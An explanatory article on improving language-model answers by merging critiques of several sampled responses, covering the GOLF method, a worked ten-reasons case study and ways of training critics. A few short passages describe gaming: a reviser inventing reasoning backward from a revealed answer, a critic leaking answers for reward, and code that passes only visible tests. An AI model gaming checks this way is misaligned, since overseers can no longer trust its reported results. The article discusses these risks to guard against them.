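# Revising language-model answers with merged critiques of several sampled responses

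## Background: sampling, critique and revision

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece in reply to a prompt. Its first answer is often not the best it can produce. In one family of methods for getting a better answer, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the developer obtains a written critique of each, and a model uses all the answers and critiques to write a single new answer. The developer can send that answer to the user or use it to train the model.

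Each answer sampled for a prompt is a candidate, and the candidates for one prompt form a group. A critique is a written comment on what is wrong with a candidate or missing from it, and often on how to fix it. The critic is the model, program or person that writes the critique. The reviser is the model that writes the new answer.

### Why one prompt gives several answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the text so far, so one different word in the opening sentence can lead to a different argument by the end. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one.

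In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer every time. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the number of requests the server handles at once changes the order in which its hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting tiny differences can swap the two most likely tokens. Keeping the order of addition constant made all 1,000 answers identical.

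Methods that need several candidate answers raise the temperature, often to 1, and sample as many as they need.

### What a score leaves out

A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. It often gives a scalar reward, a single number for how good an answer is, such as 6 out of 10, or 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Scalar rewards are convenient because software can sort answers by them, and because standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely, requires no other feedback.

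An answer might get 6 out of 10 because it is complete but contains a factual error, or because it is accurate but skips half the question. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that scores can be used to rank answers but don't show which aspect failed or what edit would help. A critique can show both. From "The sales figure is from the wrong year, and nothing here deals with cost", a reviser would know to correct the figure and cover cost.

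There is some evidence that the text of a critique helps revision, not just its verdict. *CriticGen* (2026) describes a small model that learns to produce a score, a reason for the score, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer, in that order. Its rate of improved answers was 73.54 with the full training data. The rate fell to 60.48 without the reasons, and to 61.57 without the suggestions instead, while the model's other evaluation results barely changed. However, the same model writes the reason and the rewrite, so some of the benefit may come from working on the problem while writing the reason. That benefit would not carry over to a critique from another source.

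Unlike a bare score, a critique can also lead the reviser to change something that was already correct.

### The loop for a single answer

The simplest arrangement has one draft and one critique. In the notation of Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, lightly adapted, a prompt x goes through three steps:

- draft: y₀ = G(x)
- critique: f = C(x, y₀)
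- revision: y₁ = R(x, y₀, f)

G is the model that generates the draft, C is the critic and R is the reviser. The brackets show the input to each. The critic receives the prompt and the draft, and the reviser receives the prompt, the draft and the critique.

One of Yang and colleagues' tasks is planning a day of meetings. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs a 75-minute meeting. Nancy is at Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30 minutes. The draft plan schedules Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. A small critic model identified only that Ronald's meeting lasts just 60 minutes. A larger one identified both that error and that Nancy's meeting starts before she is available. With the larger model's critique, a reviser could move the end of Ronald's meeting to 10:45 and the start of Nancy's to 11:15. With the smaller model's critique, it would have to find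 the problem with Nancy's meeting itself.

The early form of this loop is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. In it, G, C and R are the same model, given different instructions. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as a sequence of answers, y⁽⁰⁾, y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᵀ⁾, in which the model criticises each answer and revises it to produce the next. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers converge. Self-Refine is now mainly of historical interest as a system. Later work has added separate critic models, test runs, search tools and specially trained critics, but keeps the same three steps.

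### From one draft to a group

The group version starts with N candidates, y₁ to y_N, all sampled from the same prompt (the subscripts now number the candidates, not the rounds). The critic comments on each one separately:

- critiques: cᵢ = C(x, yᵢ), for i = 1 to N
- revision: y′ = R(x, (y₁, c₁), …, (y_N, c_N))

The reviser therefore uses merged feedback, which combines the critiques of several candidates for one revision. The simplest way to merge the critiques is to paste each one into the prompt below the candidate it refers to. With N candidates, the loop takes 2N + 1 model calls, compared with three for the single-answer loop. Eight candidates take 17 calls, and the last call has a very long prompt.

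The reviser receives two kinds of information. External feedback is critique from outside the model under revision, for example from a judge, an answer key or a test run. Intra-group feedback is what the reviser can learn from the other candidate responses, and it is available even without a written critique.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who built the training method GOLF on this loop, give two reasons for the extra calls in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They expect a group of responses to expose "diverse failure modes" and to contain "complementary partial ideas". In the meeting problem, one candidate might make the meeting with Ronald too short and another might visit Nancy too early. Critiques of both would show the reviser two mistakes to avoid, while a critique of either alone would cover only one. The two candidates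 may also contain the whole solution between them, since the plan that visits Nancy too early could schedule Ronald correctly.

Both hopes depend on the candidates differing from one another, which is not a safe assumption. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times, and the answers appeared to fall into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They ran a close copy of the test on 15 newer models and found one dominant idea with a long tail. Of the 750 answers, 604 used a river, 138 a sculptor, 123 a pickpocket and 102 a weaver, and there were many rarer images.

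The tail is good for group methods, but much of it came from answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. On the other hand, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety. In a random group of eight answers from their pool, six or seven would typically include a river. If the river is the weakness, eight critiques of that group will mostly repeat the same complaint.

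### Answering time and training

A developer can run either loop when the model answers a prompt, known as test time or inference time. The user gets the revised answer, but the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change. The next user's prompt therefore goes to the same model, and the extra calls must be repeated for every answer.

A developer can train the model on the revised answers so that it becomes more likely to write such answers directly. Kim and colleagues, for instance, pair each successful revision with its first draft and train the model to prefer the revision. The developer then does the extra computation for the critiques during training, and users can get the benefit from a single call to the model.

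When critique and revision are used at answering time, evaluations should measure the quality of the revised answers. Training on the revisions requires a different test, of how well the trained model answers new prompts without a critic, because the model could learn little even from excellent revisions.

### Three faults and how to count them

The quality of an essay, a list of reasons or a research report is hard to measure because there is no answer key. It helps to look for particular faults, such as redundancy, vague wording and missing coverage, which a critic can point out, a reviser can fix and an evaluator can at least try to count.

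A text is redundant when it makes the same point more than once, whether or not it uses the same words. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, measure this for lists of arguments. They ask people to pick the smallest set of points that keeps every distinct idea, and then compute

uniqueness = points kept / points in the original list

One of their lists gives five reasons for mandatory childhood vaccination. The annotator merged effectiveness, protecting others and preventing the spread of disease into "Child vaccination saves lives", and kept the suffering of children as a separate point. That left two distinct points out of five, a uniqueness of 0.4. The example also shows how much the score depends on the annotator, since someone else might well count protecting other people separately.

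For longer texts, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) has a judge compare every pair of paragraphs, score each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap, and average the scores. A single repeated paragraph barely lowers this average. Ten paragraphs make 45 pairs, so a report with one paragraph repeated outright, and no other overlap, would still score about 3.9.

Vague wording is harder to identify. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes it as many non-specific claims in place of a few specific ones. A specific answer about the benefits of exercise is that it "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", while a vague one is that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". One could measure specificity by splitting an answer into claims and calculating the share that give a quantity, a mechanism or an example.

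Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, treat vagueness as part of low density, or too little content for the length. They propose automatic measures of density, such as the number of ideas per word and how hard each word is to predict. Three professional editors also marked low density by hand. Their agreement was 0.55 by one statistic and 0.17 by another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Shaib and colleagues trust the higher figure more because the editors used the labels at different rates.

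Judge models can favour vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, and prepared two answers to each, one vaguer than the other. The reward models they tested, which are trained to give scalar rewards, disagreed with the majority of human readers on more than half of the pairs and tended to favour the vaguer answer more than people did. Judges built on general-purpose models showed the same tendency. A reviser that replaced facts with generalities might therefore score higher.

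Coverage is what the answer should contain and does. The usual way to count it comes from evaluations of search systems. As *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) explains, an assessor first lists "nuggets", facts that an answer either contains or does not, and marks each as vital or merely good to have. The assessor then checks every answer against the list. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) gives two formulas that work well as a pair:

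- nugget recall = nuggets covered / nuggets on the list
- nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences in the answer

Missing coverage is then 1 minus recall. Density is needed because recall alone rewards length. Suppose there are ten nuggets. A draft covers six of them in eight sentences, and a revision covers eight in twenty sentences. Recall rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but density drops from 0.75 to 0.4 nuggets per sentence.

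*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a team's account of a public evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports that longer answers to the same question tended to have higher coverage. The average correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 in the first batch, which used rubrics based on human intuition, and 0.72 in the second, which used automatically generated nuggets. The team notes that this does not prove length causes higher coverage, since the longer answers came from differently built systems. But a reviser with eight candidates has plenty of material to add, and coverage scores will not penalise it for adding too much.

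### The rival explanation

A revised answer may beat the first draft on all three counts even if the critique contributed nothing. The reviser gets a second attempt at the prompt with a finished draft to work from, and a capable model might have found the same faults unaided. Kim and colleagues warn that a strong reviser can improve an answer without following the feedback, and that sound feedback can fail because the reviser cannot carry it out.

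Comparing the revision with the draft cannot settle the matter, since both explanations predict an improvement. What can is a no-critique control, in which the reviser rewrites the answer without any critique. Yang and colleagues run their pipeline with and without the critic, keep the other models fixed, and take the difference:

gain from critique = score of R(x, y₀, f) − score of R(x, y₀)

To measure the effect of critiques when the reviser sees a group of N candidate responses, the control must keep all N candidates and remove only the critiques. Otherwise, any improvement that comes from seeing the other candidates would be attributed to the critiques. If revisions with and without critiques score about the same, the N calls to the critic were unnecessary.

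## A worked example: four lists of ten reasons become one

Huang and colleagues end their paper on GOLF with a case study of one prompt, "Give me 10 reasons why AI should not replace humans." The case study includes four candidate lists, a critique of each, a summary of the feedback and the final list. The items are short, so a reader can check by hand where each final reason came from.

### The candidates and their critiques

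All four candidates include empathy or emotional intelligence, creativity, ethics and an understanding of context. Their remaining items differ, and the critic found different faults in each candidate.

- Candidate 1 also lists adaptability, learning, human oversight and the breadth of human abilities. Its item on common sense refers to "hallway corridor" problems without explaining them. The critic praised the coverage but thought that judgment, common sense and ethics overlapped, and that adaptability and learning did too. It also called the "hallway corridor" reference unclear and asked for better examples.
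- Candidate 2 adds accountability, personalisation and job creation. The critic thought that emotional intelligence and the human touch in service industries made much the same point. It also complained that the item on physical and emotional labour drifted towards misuse.
- Candidate 3 adds cultural understanding, critical thinking, and human rights and dignity. The critic called it well written but objected that it left out the social and economic effects of automation, such as job displacement and inequality. It also saw an overlap between accountability and moral judgment.
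- Candidate 4 adds health, local knowledge and the purpose people find in work. One item starts with two stray letters, "sj Job fulfillment and purpose". The critic pointed out the typo and thought that critical thinking, learning and value-laden decisions were too close together.

The merged feedback condenses these comments into four instructions. The reviser should remove "sj" and undefined terms such as "hallway corridor", separate closely related themes, add a socioeconomic point, and keep every reason distinct and relevant while shortening long explanations. It is unclear whether the reviser received this summary, because the reviser prompt that Huang and colleagues give for such tasks includes each candidate and its critique but no summary.

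The final list has ten short headings, each followed by one sentence. The eighth, on economic and societal stability, reads "Large-scale replacement risks job displacement, widening inequality, and downstream social instability."

### Which faults the revision repaired

The two surface faults are gone. No item contains "sj", and the item on common sense now refers to implied meaning and social cues instead of hallway corridors. But these repairs are weak evidence that the critiques helped. Each fault occurred in only one candidate, so the reviser had three other lists without it, and a capable model would be unlikely to copy a stray "sj" into a new answer even without a critique.

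The request for clearer examples had less effect. It is missing from the merged feedback, which only warns against undefined terms. The reviser removed the confusing example but did not add a concrete one. The closest thing to an example in the final list is the remark that cultural norms matter in "education, law, and public services".

The overlaps are more interesting because the reviser handled them in different ways. The merged feedback names three pairs of themes to separate:

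- Learning and adaptability became one reason, about how people cope with new situations.
- Ethics and accountability stayed as two reasons, with sentences that tell them apart. Accountability is about who can explain a decision and bear responsibility for harm, while ethics is about trade-offs between values such as fairness and dignity.
- Empathy and social connection also stayed as two reasons, but they still overlap. The first sentence is about comfort and trust, and the second is about relationships, mentorship and community support. Someone who comforts a bereaved neighbour is providing both.

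Candidate 4 already had separate items for empathy and human connection, and its critique contained no objection to them. The merged feedback did include the problem, but its instruction about "separating" the two themes was ambiguous. The reviser followed it by keeping both items and wording them differently.

The revision most clearly follows the critique in adding the missing economic point. The critique included a request for job displacement and inequality, and both are in the final list. We can only tell how much the critique contributed by checking what the other candidates already contained.

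### Where the ten final reasons came from

The table below traces each final reason to the numbered candidates. The middle column lists the candidates that make substantially the same point, and the last column lists looser matches. Another reader might move a few entries between these columns.

| Final reason | Same point in candidate | Related item in candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empathy and care | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
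| 2. Accountability | 2, 3, 4 | 1 (human oversight) |
| 3. Human values and ethics | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| 4. Context and common sense | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| 5. Creativity and originality | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| 6. Adaptation to novelty | 1, 3, 4 | 2 (decisions in uncertainty) |
| 7. Social connection | 3, 4 | 1 (social roles), 2 (human touch in service) |
| 8. Economic and societal stability | 2 (job creation, economic benefits) | 1 (job diversity), 4 (job fulfilment) |
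| 9. Cultural and local understanding | 3 (culture), 4 (local knowledge) | 1, 2 (context) |
| 10. Meaning and purpose | 4 | none |

Every reason in the final list has a source in at least one candidate. Candidate 4 alone has nine of the ten, if its item on local and contextual knowledge counts towards both reason 4 and reason 9. Candidate 2 has the remaining one, so a reviser with just those two lists could have found all ten topics.

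The critic was right that candidate 3 didn't mention jobs, but candidates 1, 2 and 4 all did, and candidate 2 listed "Job creation and economic benefits" as a separate reason. The critic comments on one candidate at a time, so its critique could not take the other lists into account. The reviser received all four lists and could have taken the economic point from candidate 2 without any critique.

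The critique may still have shaped the content of that point. The word "inequality" is not in any of the four lists as printed. It and "job displacement" first appear in the critique of candidate 3, and "societal stability" first appears in the merged feedback. The final sentence uses all three ideas. The wording of this one reason out of ten is the best evidence in the example that the feedback had an effect. Even so, the critic may have taken the idea from the reference answer, which this system shows to the critic but not to the reviser.

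### How much a group can supply without a critic

Four samples from a language model will probably share many reasons. *Artificial Hivemind* had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times and measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8.

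That figure overstates how often the ideas are the same, because answers to one prompt share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. In the ten-reasons example, the overlap can be counted directly, without a similarity score. Four of the final reasons appear in all four candidates.

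Merging can still help when samples overlap this much. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) tested a method that uses no critic. For questions whose answer is a list of names, they sampled 50 lists from ChatGPT, grouped items with nearly the same spelling, and kept the groups that occurred often enough. On the QAMPARI test set, the share of correct names found rose from 13.82% for a single list to 20.50% for the merged one. Precision, the share of listed names that were correct, also rose slightly, from 21.35% to 22.98%, even though the merged lists were longer, with about seven names instead of five.

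Choosing a single list, without merging, also achieved most of the gain in coverage. Thirukovalluru and colleagues found 19.21% of the correct names when they used the same counts to choose the list with the most commonly repeated items. The ten-reasons example is similar, since candidate 4 alone comes close to the final list.

However, counting repeated items is a crude way to choose. Perfect selection from the same 50 samples would have yielded 40.06% of the correct names, almost twice the share in the merged lists. With the ten reasons, keeping only points made by at least two candidates would discard the purpose people find in work, which only candidate 4 mentions, and possibly the economic point. Critiques that include the reasons a rare point matters could work better than counting.

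Merging may not require a language model either. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Shamay, 2026) compares two ways of combining the results after a model picked out relevant items from workplace messages five times. Asking the model to merge the results did no better than keeping every item picked in any of the five runs. This was a small test, with one model and one person's messages. The task also suits pooling better than the ten-reasons prompt does, because each message has an identifier, which makes duplicates easy to remove. Pooling the four printed lists would give 37 reasons even after removing exact duplicates. The user asked for ten, so merging them also requires deciding which reasons are the same and which to leave out.

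### What the final list lost and what it gained

The reviser left out several points that no critique had recommended removing. Candidate 2's item on customisation and personalisation and candidate 4's item on physical and mental health are both missing, though they differ from everything in the final list. Critical thinking and problem-solving, which was in candidates 3 and 4, is also missing, but the critic had flagged it as similar to other items in candidate 4. The list had only ten places, so keeping both empathy and social connection left no room for health.

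The final list is not obviously less repetitive than the best of its sources. If we merge the overlaps the critic named, candidates 1 to 4 score 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for uniqueness, the share of distinct points. The final list scores 0.8 if we merge empathy with social connection, and common sense with cultural understanding. These scores are rough, and the candidates' are probably too high, because the critic only gave examples of overlap and missed at least one in candidate 4.

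The most visible gain is that every final reason comes with a sentence on why it matters. The candidates are almost entirely bare phrases, such as "Creativity and innovation". If the four lists are complete, the reviser wrote nearly all of the explanation itself.

Huang and colleagues probably shortened the printed candidates to fit them on the page. The merged feedback includes an instruction to "tighten overly long explanations", but the printed candidates have no explanations. The critic also complains that an item on physical and emotional labour drifts towards misuse, which makes little sense if the item was just those four words.

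If so, much of the apparent improvement could come from how the example was presented. The original lists may have had longer and better explanations than the revision. One of them may even have discussed inequality, which would remove the best sign that the critiques contributed something. The case study therefore cannot show whether the revision made the answer more specific or whether it made it shorter. The table's comparison of topics is more reliable, since shortening an item to its heading should not change its topic.

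### What one example can establish

The example shows that the loop can work as intended on an open-ended prompt. The critic found faults that a human reader can recognise, and the final list avoids most of them while drawing on more than one candidate. The example also makes the likely failures easier to picture. Condensing the feedback can drop a request, and a reviser can respond to a complaint about overlap by rewording both items without removing the overlap.

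We can't tell from this example how often any of this happens. Huang and colleagues included it "to illustrate the effectiveness of group-level feedback", so they had a reason to pick a case that went well. Chosen examples can be unrepresentative. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the metaphors about time discussed earlier were a favourable case for the claim that answers are repetitive, not a typical one.

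There may also have been a second round of selection. During training, GOLF samples eight candidates for a prompt and then eight revisions, but the case study shows only four candidates and one revision. Huang and colleagues do not explain how they chose these. They also give no scores for the candidates or the final list, so it is unclear whether the judge preferred the revision.

The case study's largest gap is that it includes no revision written without critiques. The instruction to combine the best parts of all the candidates might have been enough for the reviser to produce a similar list. In a no-critique control, the same reviser would write several new lists from the four full-length candidates alone. If most of the new lists still dropped "sj", included jobs and mentioned inequality, the critiques would have added little in this case. If inequality appeared only when the reviser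 saw the critiques, that would be evidence that the critic supplied the idea. Huang and colleagues test removing critiques, both in training runs and in revisions of failed answers to mathematics problems, but they report only overall scores, which don't show what the critiques contributed to this list.

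## Where the critiques come from and what the critic knows

In the ten-reasons example, the critic had read a reference answer that the reviser never saw, and the word "inequality" may have come from it. Other systems use critics that know more or less than this, such as the model that wrote the draft, a program with the answer key, or a person who knows the subject well. How to interpret a better revision depends on the critic, because some critiques help the reviser think and others supply part of the answer.

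The critic's knowledge also limits where a developer can use it, since a new user's question has no answer key.

| Source of critique | What it can add | Available for a new user's prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | A second look at the draft | Yes |
| A larger model | More knowledge and skill | Yes, at a higher cost |
| A judge with a reference answer | The contents of a better answer | Rarely |
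| An answer key | The correct answer | No |
| A constraint checker | Exact counts | Only for requests that a program can check |
| Tests and error messages | What the code does when it runs | Only if someone has written tests |
| People | Experience, facts and preferences | Rarely, and slowly |

### Critics that see only the prompt and the draft

A model that criticises its own draft has only the information it had when it wrote the draft. Its criticism can still help when checking is easier than writing. For example, adding up the lengths of the planned meetings is easier than planning the day. But if the model made a mistake because it misunderstands the subject, it will probably misjudge the draft for the same reason.

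In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested self-critique on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-14B solved 14.4% of the problems at first and 14.5% after criticising and revising its own solutions. It correctly judged whether a solution was right only 51.8% of the time. A model of the same size trained in long reasoning rose from about 49% to 50.0% in one of the paper's tables and 52.1% in another.

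A larger critic may supply knowledge that the reviser lacks. Kim and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters, to critique the writing of Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion. On WritingBench, a 100-point writing test, Qwen3-8B's revisions scored 1.49 points higher than its drafts with these critiques and 0.97 points higher with no critique, so the larger model's critiques added about half a point.

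### A judge that has read a better answer

GOLF's critic for open-ended prompts is a judge model with 235 billion parameters. It reads the user's question, the candidate answer and a reference answer written by GPT-4o. It compares the two answers step by step, writes a critique of the candidate, and then gives a verdict on which is better. The verdict becomes the reward. The reviser receives the critique and the candidate's score, but not the reference answer.

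Huang and colleagues try to keep the reference answer out of the critique. They instruct the judge to write "as if there is ONLY ONE answer", never to hint at a second one, and not to copy or paraphrase the reference. In the same instructions, they ask the judge to point out what is missing from the candidate answer and suggest concrete additions.

These instructions are in tension. An omission is easiest to notice by comparing the answer with one that includes the point, and the judge has just done that. Suppose the reference list of reasons mentions inequality and the candidate doesn't. The judge can write "add the effect on inequality" without quoting the reference or revealing that it exists. That critique follows the instructions but still gives the reviser an idea from GPT-4o that the reviser might never have produced by itself.

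The source of a good idea hardly matters to a developer who wants a better training example, but it does matter for the claim that critique helps a model find and fix its own faults. The same improvement could come from passing a stronger model's ideas to a weaker one. Results with a critic that sees a reference answer also may not carry over to a new user's prompt, for which nobody has written one.

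Huang and colleagues also include a judge prompt without a reference answer, which they use for a competing training method. With this prompt, the judge describes an ideal answer, if it can, and compares the candidate with it. Running GOLF with critiques from this prompt would show how much the reference answer contributes.

RefineBench, a test of how well models revise, gives some idea of how much privileged information can help. A revision passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist. In Huang and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed 13.79% of the time when it revised unaided and 31.75% when it could read the checklist. The checklist raised the pass rate of a version trained with GOLF from 28.41% to 57.07%. These gains come from seeing the grading criteria, which a critic without the checklist would have to guess.

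### Feedback that contains the correct answer

For mathematics, GOLF gives each failed attempt the same sentence, stating that the answer is incorrect and giving the right one, instead of a written diagnosis. Huang and colleagues chose this because accurate criticism of individual steps is hard to obtain.

A critique that gives only the correct answer, such as 204, does not show where any of the attempts went wrong. The reviser has to work that out by comparing the attempts with the answer. Several such critiques contain no more information than one, since they all give the same number, so any advantage of using a group must come from the attempts themselves.

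The reviser could copy the number and invent an argument that leads to it. Huang and colleagues tell it to use "genuine mathematical reasoning" and not to work backwards. But the scoring program checks only the final answer, so a faulty argument that ends in 204 counts as a success. The share of revisions with the correct answer is therefore a poor measure of the reviser's reasoning.

Tang and colleagues, by contrast, try to keep the critic from revealing the answer. The instructions in their critic prompt end with "Do not expose any answer!", and they removed critiques that risked giving away the solution from the critic's initial training examples. Their later training, described below, could still encourage leaks because it rewards a critique when the revisions reach the correct answer and does not penalize stating that answer. A critic that can solve the problem could therefore earn a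 high reward by including the answer in its critique.

Merely telling a reviser that its answer is wrong can reveal the right one. If a question has two possible answers, the reviser can switch to the other.

### Programs and test runs

Some critiques come from ordinary software. For prompts with checkable requirements, GOLF runs a small program on each candidate and turns the result into a sentence. One program counts the different words in an answer. If the user asked for at least 100 different words and the candidate has 87, the feedback includes both numbers and a statement that the candidate does not meet the requirement. If the candidate has enough, the feedback includes a statement that it meets the requirement.

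The requirement this critic checks is already in the user's prompt, so the critic uses no hidden information. It adds an exact count, which language models often get wrong. The critique gives the reviser the shortfall of 13 words, but the reviser still has to find those words, and the program doesn't measure whether they improve the answer. A developer could run the same check for a real user if someone has written a program for that kind of request.

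Code gives the critic more information because it can be run. When a program fails, the error message may give the line number where it stopped, and a failed test shows an input for which the result was wrong. Neither the reviser nor a larger model can be sure of these facts without running the code.

Tests can also reveal answers, since a reviser that sees the expected output could write code that handles only that case. To guard against this in their evaluation, Huang and colleagues randomly chose half of the hidden tests for each problem to provide feedback during training and used the other half to measure the results. Code that handles only the feedback tests would probably fail the others.

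### Critiques by people

A human critic can notice that an answer would offend its reader, or that a recommended procedure doesn't work in practice. Human critiques are expensive, so researchers use a small number of them to train a model critic.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 60,000 pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer was better, but only 12,000 of the pairs came with a written human critique. They used a large language model to turn each of these critiques into a list of key points that a good critique of that pair should mention. They trained a second model to write such lists for pairs without a human critique, and a third to check a critique against a list.

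The checker marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the score of the critique is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. If it had omitted the misstated point instead, it would score 6/8, or 0.75, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The critic receives this score as a bonus only if it also picks the better answer.

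The bonus appears to make critiques more reliable. Among the pairs that the critic judged correctly, 17.14% had a critique that disagreed with the human's main arguments, compared with 25.81% without the bonus. A critic that learns only from its verdicts can be right for bad reasons, because it will often pick the better of two answers by luck.

Li and colleagues also limit what they tell the critic. When every attempt at a pair picks the wrong answer, the critic tries again with the key points and the marks for one of its failed critiques. The prompt doesn't reveal the correct verdict or that its earlier choice was wrong, since knowing either would let the critic switch its choice without improving its reasons.

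The finished critic works without the human critiques or the key points. It has learned from people which faults they tend to mention, but it lacks the particular facts an expert would bring to a new question.

### Training a critic to write useful critiques

A critic that can tell good answers from bad ones may still not help a reviser. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques by a larger model. Its accuracy in judging solutions rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revisions based on its critiques solved only 15.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 14.5% before. The critiques usually located the error but gave vague advice about fixing it.

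Researchers have therefore started to reward critics according to whether their critiques improve the answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a critic write four critiques of each draft and a reviser write five revisions for each critique. A judge compared each revision with the draft twice, swapping their order, which gave ten comparisons per critique. The critique's reward was the share of these comparisons that the revisions won, with a tie counting as half a win.

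Training the critic on the results of revision worked better than training it on a judge's preferences between critiques. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the critic, revisions beat the draft in 70.8% of comparisons before training, 72.3% after training on the judge's preferences, and 81.1% after training on the results of revision.

Tang and colleagues use a similar reward for mathematics. The critic gets one point for a correct verdict on the solution. If it correctly marks a solution as wrong, it also gets a bonus equal to the fraction of eight revisions that reach the correct answer. With the same amount of training, revisions solved 19.6% of the AIME problems when the critic was rewarded only for verdicts, and 21.2% when the later part of training also rewarded successful revisions. The baseline was 15.0%, so most of the improvement came from better verdicts. That makes sense because the reviser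 rewrites a solution only when the critic marks it wrong, so more accurate verdicts also protect correct solutions from unnecessary changes.

Rewarding the result has a weakness, because the critic also gets credit for improvements that the reviser made unaided. Kim and colleagues designed their reward, TAISCORE (short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), to deal with this. It works as follows:

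1. Qwen3-8B writes a draft.
2. The critic, which starts as another copy of Qwen3-8B, writes four different critiques of that draft.
3. The model that wrote the draft revises it four times, once with each critique.
4. For each revision, a judge reads the prompt, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It gives separate marks from 1 to 10 for whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the weakness in question has improved, and whether both texts stay faithful to the prompt.
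5. The judge then gives an overall mark from 1 to 10, which is the reward.
6. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques with above-average marks and less likely to write the others.

The last step uses each mark's difference from the average of the four, divided by their standard deviation. If the marks are 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.2, so the first critique gets about +1.6, the second 0, and the other two about −0.8 each. Because all four critiques concern the same draft and go to the same reviser, an easy prompt or a strong reviser doesn't give any of them an advantage.

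Luck can still matter, since each critique leads to only one revision, whereas Yu and colleagues used five. TAISCORE can detect that a revision matches the advice but not that the advice caused the change, because the judge never sees what the reviser would have written without the critique. If a critique asks for a stronger ending and the revision has one, the judge will probably credit the critique, even if the reviser would have changed the ending anyway.

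On WritingBench, revisions made with the TAISCORE critic scored 2.78 points higher than the drafts. The gain was 2.11 points when Kim and colleagues trained the critic with a reward only for better revisions, and 1.90 when they rewarded only the apparent quality of the critique. All three trained critics beat the untrained gpt-oss-120B, which is about fifteen times their size and produced a gain of 1.49 points. TAISCORE's advantage over rewarding only better revisions is small, at 0.67 points out of 100.

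The reward depends on scores from one judge, gpt-oss-120B. To check those scores, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions using the same instructions. The two judges shared a top choice for 89.5% of the prompts, although ties make such a match easier. When both gave two revisions different scores, they ranked the same one higher 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores therefore don't just reflect one model's quirks, but this agreement doesn't show that people would give the same scores.

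A critic can also go out of date as the writer improves. Kim and colleagues therefore trained both models in each of three rounds, first the critic on the current writer and then the writer on its own successful revisions. The writer's unaided score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72, compared with 75.96 when they trained each model once on the same total number of examples. It also helped to train the critic with the same model it would later critique. Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points with a critic trained using Qwen3-8B as the reviser, and 2.29 points with one trained using Llama-3.2-3B.

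The small model in *CriticGen* learned without rewards, by imitating examples that GPT-5 wrote. The critic's extra knowledge therefore comes from a larger model, during training. Removing either the reasons or the suggestions cut the rate of improved answers from 73.54% to about 61%. A model trained on the rewritten answers alone reached 62.35%, slightly more than either partial version, so the reasons and suggestions helped only when the model had learned to write both.

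### How much the size of the critic matters

The evidence suggests that developers are usually better off spending money on the reviser than on the largest critic available.

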